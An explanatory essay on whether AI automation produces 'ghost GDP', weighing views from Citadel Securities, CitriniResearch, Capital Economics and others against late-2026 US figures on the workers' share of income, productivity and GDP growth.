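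Citadel Securities also expects AI to reduce prices, which would let people buy more. If competition forces the insurance office to charge $3 million instead of $10 million, the $7 million goes to its customers instead of its owners. But lower prices help most when people still have an income and few fixed debts. Suppose someone earns $60,000, pays $20,000 a year on a mortgage and has to take a job at $45,000. She has $25,000 left for everything else instead of $40,000, so other prices would have to fall by 37.5% for her to buy as much as before. Chen adds that firms with little competition may keep the savings as profit, and that AI may do little to reduce the cost of housing or healthcare.

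Citadel Securities argues that demand would keep falling only if AI spread much faster and replaced nearly all workers, while governments did nothing, investment stayed weak and computing power had no limits. The supply of computing power may well slow this, because firms all trying to replace staff at once would push up its price until some people were cheaper to employ. These are good reasons to doubt that total demand would collapse. But demand could hold up even if the insurance office's former staff got none of the $7 million, and Citadel Securities says little about how they would get any.

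*On that AI "doom loop"* (Shearing, 2026) comes closer to an answer. Shearing, the chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, points out that one firm's lost revenue is another's lower cost. If agents put travel agencies out of business, travellers have more to spend on other things, just as the bicycle's buyer and seller gained when they no longer needed a dealer. He concedes that demand could fall if a few technology firms made huge profits and saved them. Governments could then tax those profits and redistribute them through public spending, and he cites the pandemic as proof that governments will act on a large scale in a crisis.

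But pandemic support was temporary, and people whose jobs never came back would need permanent help. CitriniResearch notes that the American government depends heavily on taxes on people's work, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed money, unless it taxed profits more. Some governments might not be able to tax the profits at all. In the scenario, AI takes over much of the work of India's software services industry, which exports over $200 billion a year, and many of the people who receive the income from that work live in other countries.

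The speed of the response also matters. In Chen's simulations of rapid AI progress, large payments to workers within six months kept their share of income above 40%, while without any response it fell towards zero. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares on everyone's behalf, as Alaska's does, because people's income would then rise with profits.

There is some evidence that automation and equality can coexist. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, points to Denmark and Sweden, which use many industrial robots but have some of the lowest income inequality in the developed world. Denmark spends 2.05% of its GDP on programmes that help people find work, and Sweden 1.27%, compared with 0.10% in the United States. But those programmes help people move to other jobs, so they would be much less useful if AI could do nearly all jobs.

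### Fake output, unequal shares and missing customers

The phrase "ghost GDP" makes it easy to confuse three claims. The first is that the output is fake and nobody gets anything useful, as when a bot opens a page with a helmet advert. The second is that the output is real and somebody enjoys it, but most people get little of the income. The third is that demand fails, so firms could make useful things but don't, because the people who want them have no money.

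In CitriniResearch's scenario, income is shared so unequally that demand falls. The machines really do the work of the people they replace, so better fraud checks would not help. Taxes or shared ownership could help with both the inequality and the weak demand. More spending by owners would support demand but might leave income as unequally shared as before.

Income can also be shared badly for a long time without a collapse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, notes that British output per person grew in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who had written about it.

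### American pay and spending in late 2026

American figures for late 2026 look most like real output that is badly shared. Workers' share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

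Workers can earn more even if their share of income falls, since 50% of $130 is $65 and 60% of $100 is only $60. But recent pay has not kept up with output. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for inflation, were 0.1% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*, 2026).

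Demand shows little sign of failing. fromeach's *Government reports fastest growth in a year* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, in the same month that wage growth hit a five-year low. Firms would not normally expand if they couldn't sell what they made. But total GDP doesn't show whether the buyers were households or data centre builders, or which households were buying. Furman estimates that the stock market boom raised American GDP by encouraging people to spend, which suggests that owners are consuming some of their gains. That spending could shrink quickly if share prices fell.

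These figures can't show whether any of the output was fake or wasted, because GDP includes some spending on rivalry and on assets that nobody uses.

They also don't show that AI caused the fall in workers' share of national income. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, production moving abroad and, more recently, automation, and says AI may also be contributing. By Chen's definition, the United States already had a lot of ghost GDP before ChatGPT was released.

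Evidence on particular jobs is mixed. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that pay rose more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But pay in those occupations had also risen more slowly from 2015 to 2019, and the extra slowdown after that could be chance. By contrast, Kandasamy cites research that found weekly wages in the industries most exposed to AI rose 16.7% from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% across the economy. Kandasamy also cites a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, mainly because fewer were finding jobs. Both findings would make sense if AI makes experienced staff more valuable while firms hire fewer beginners, in which case average wages could rise while some young people earned nothing.
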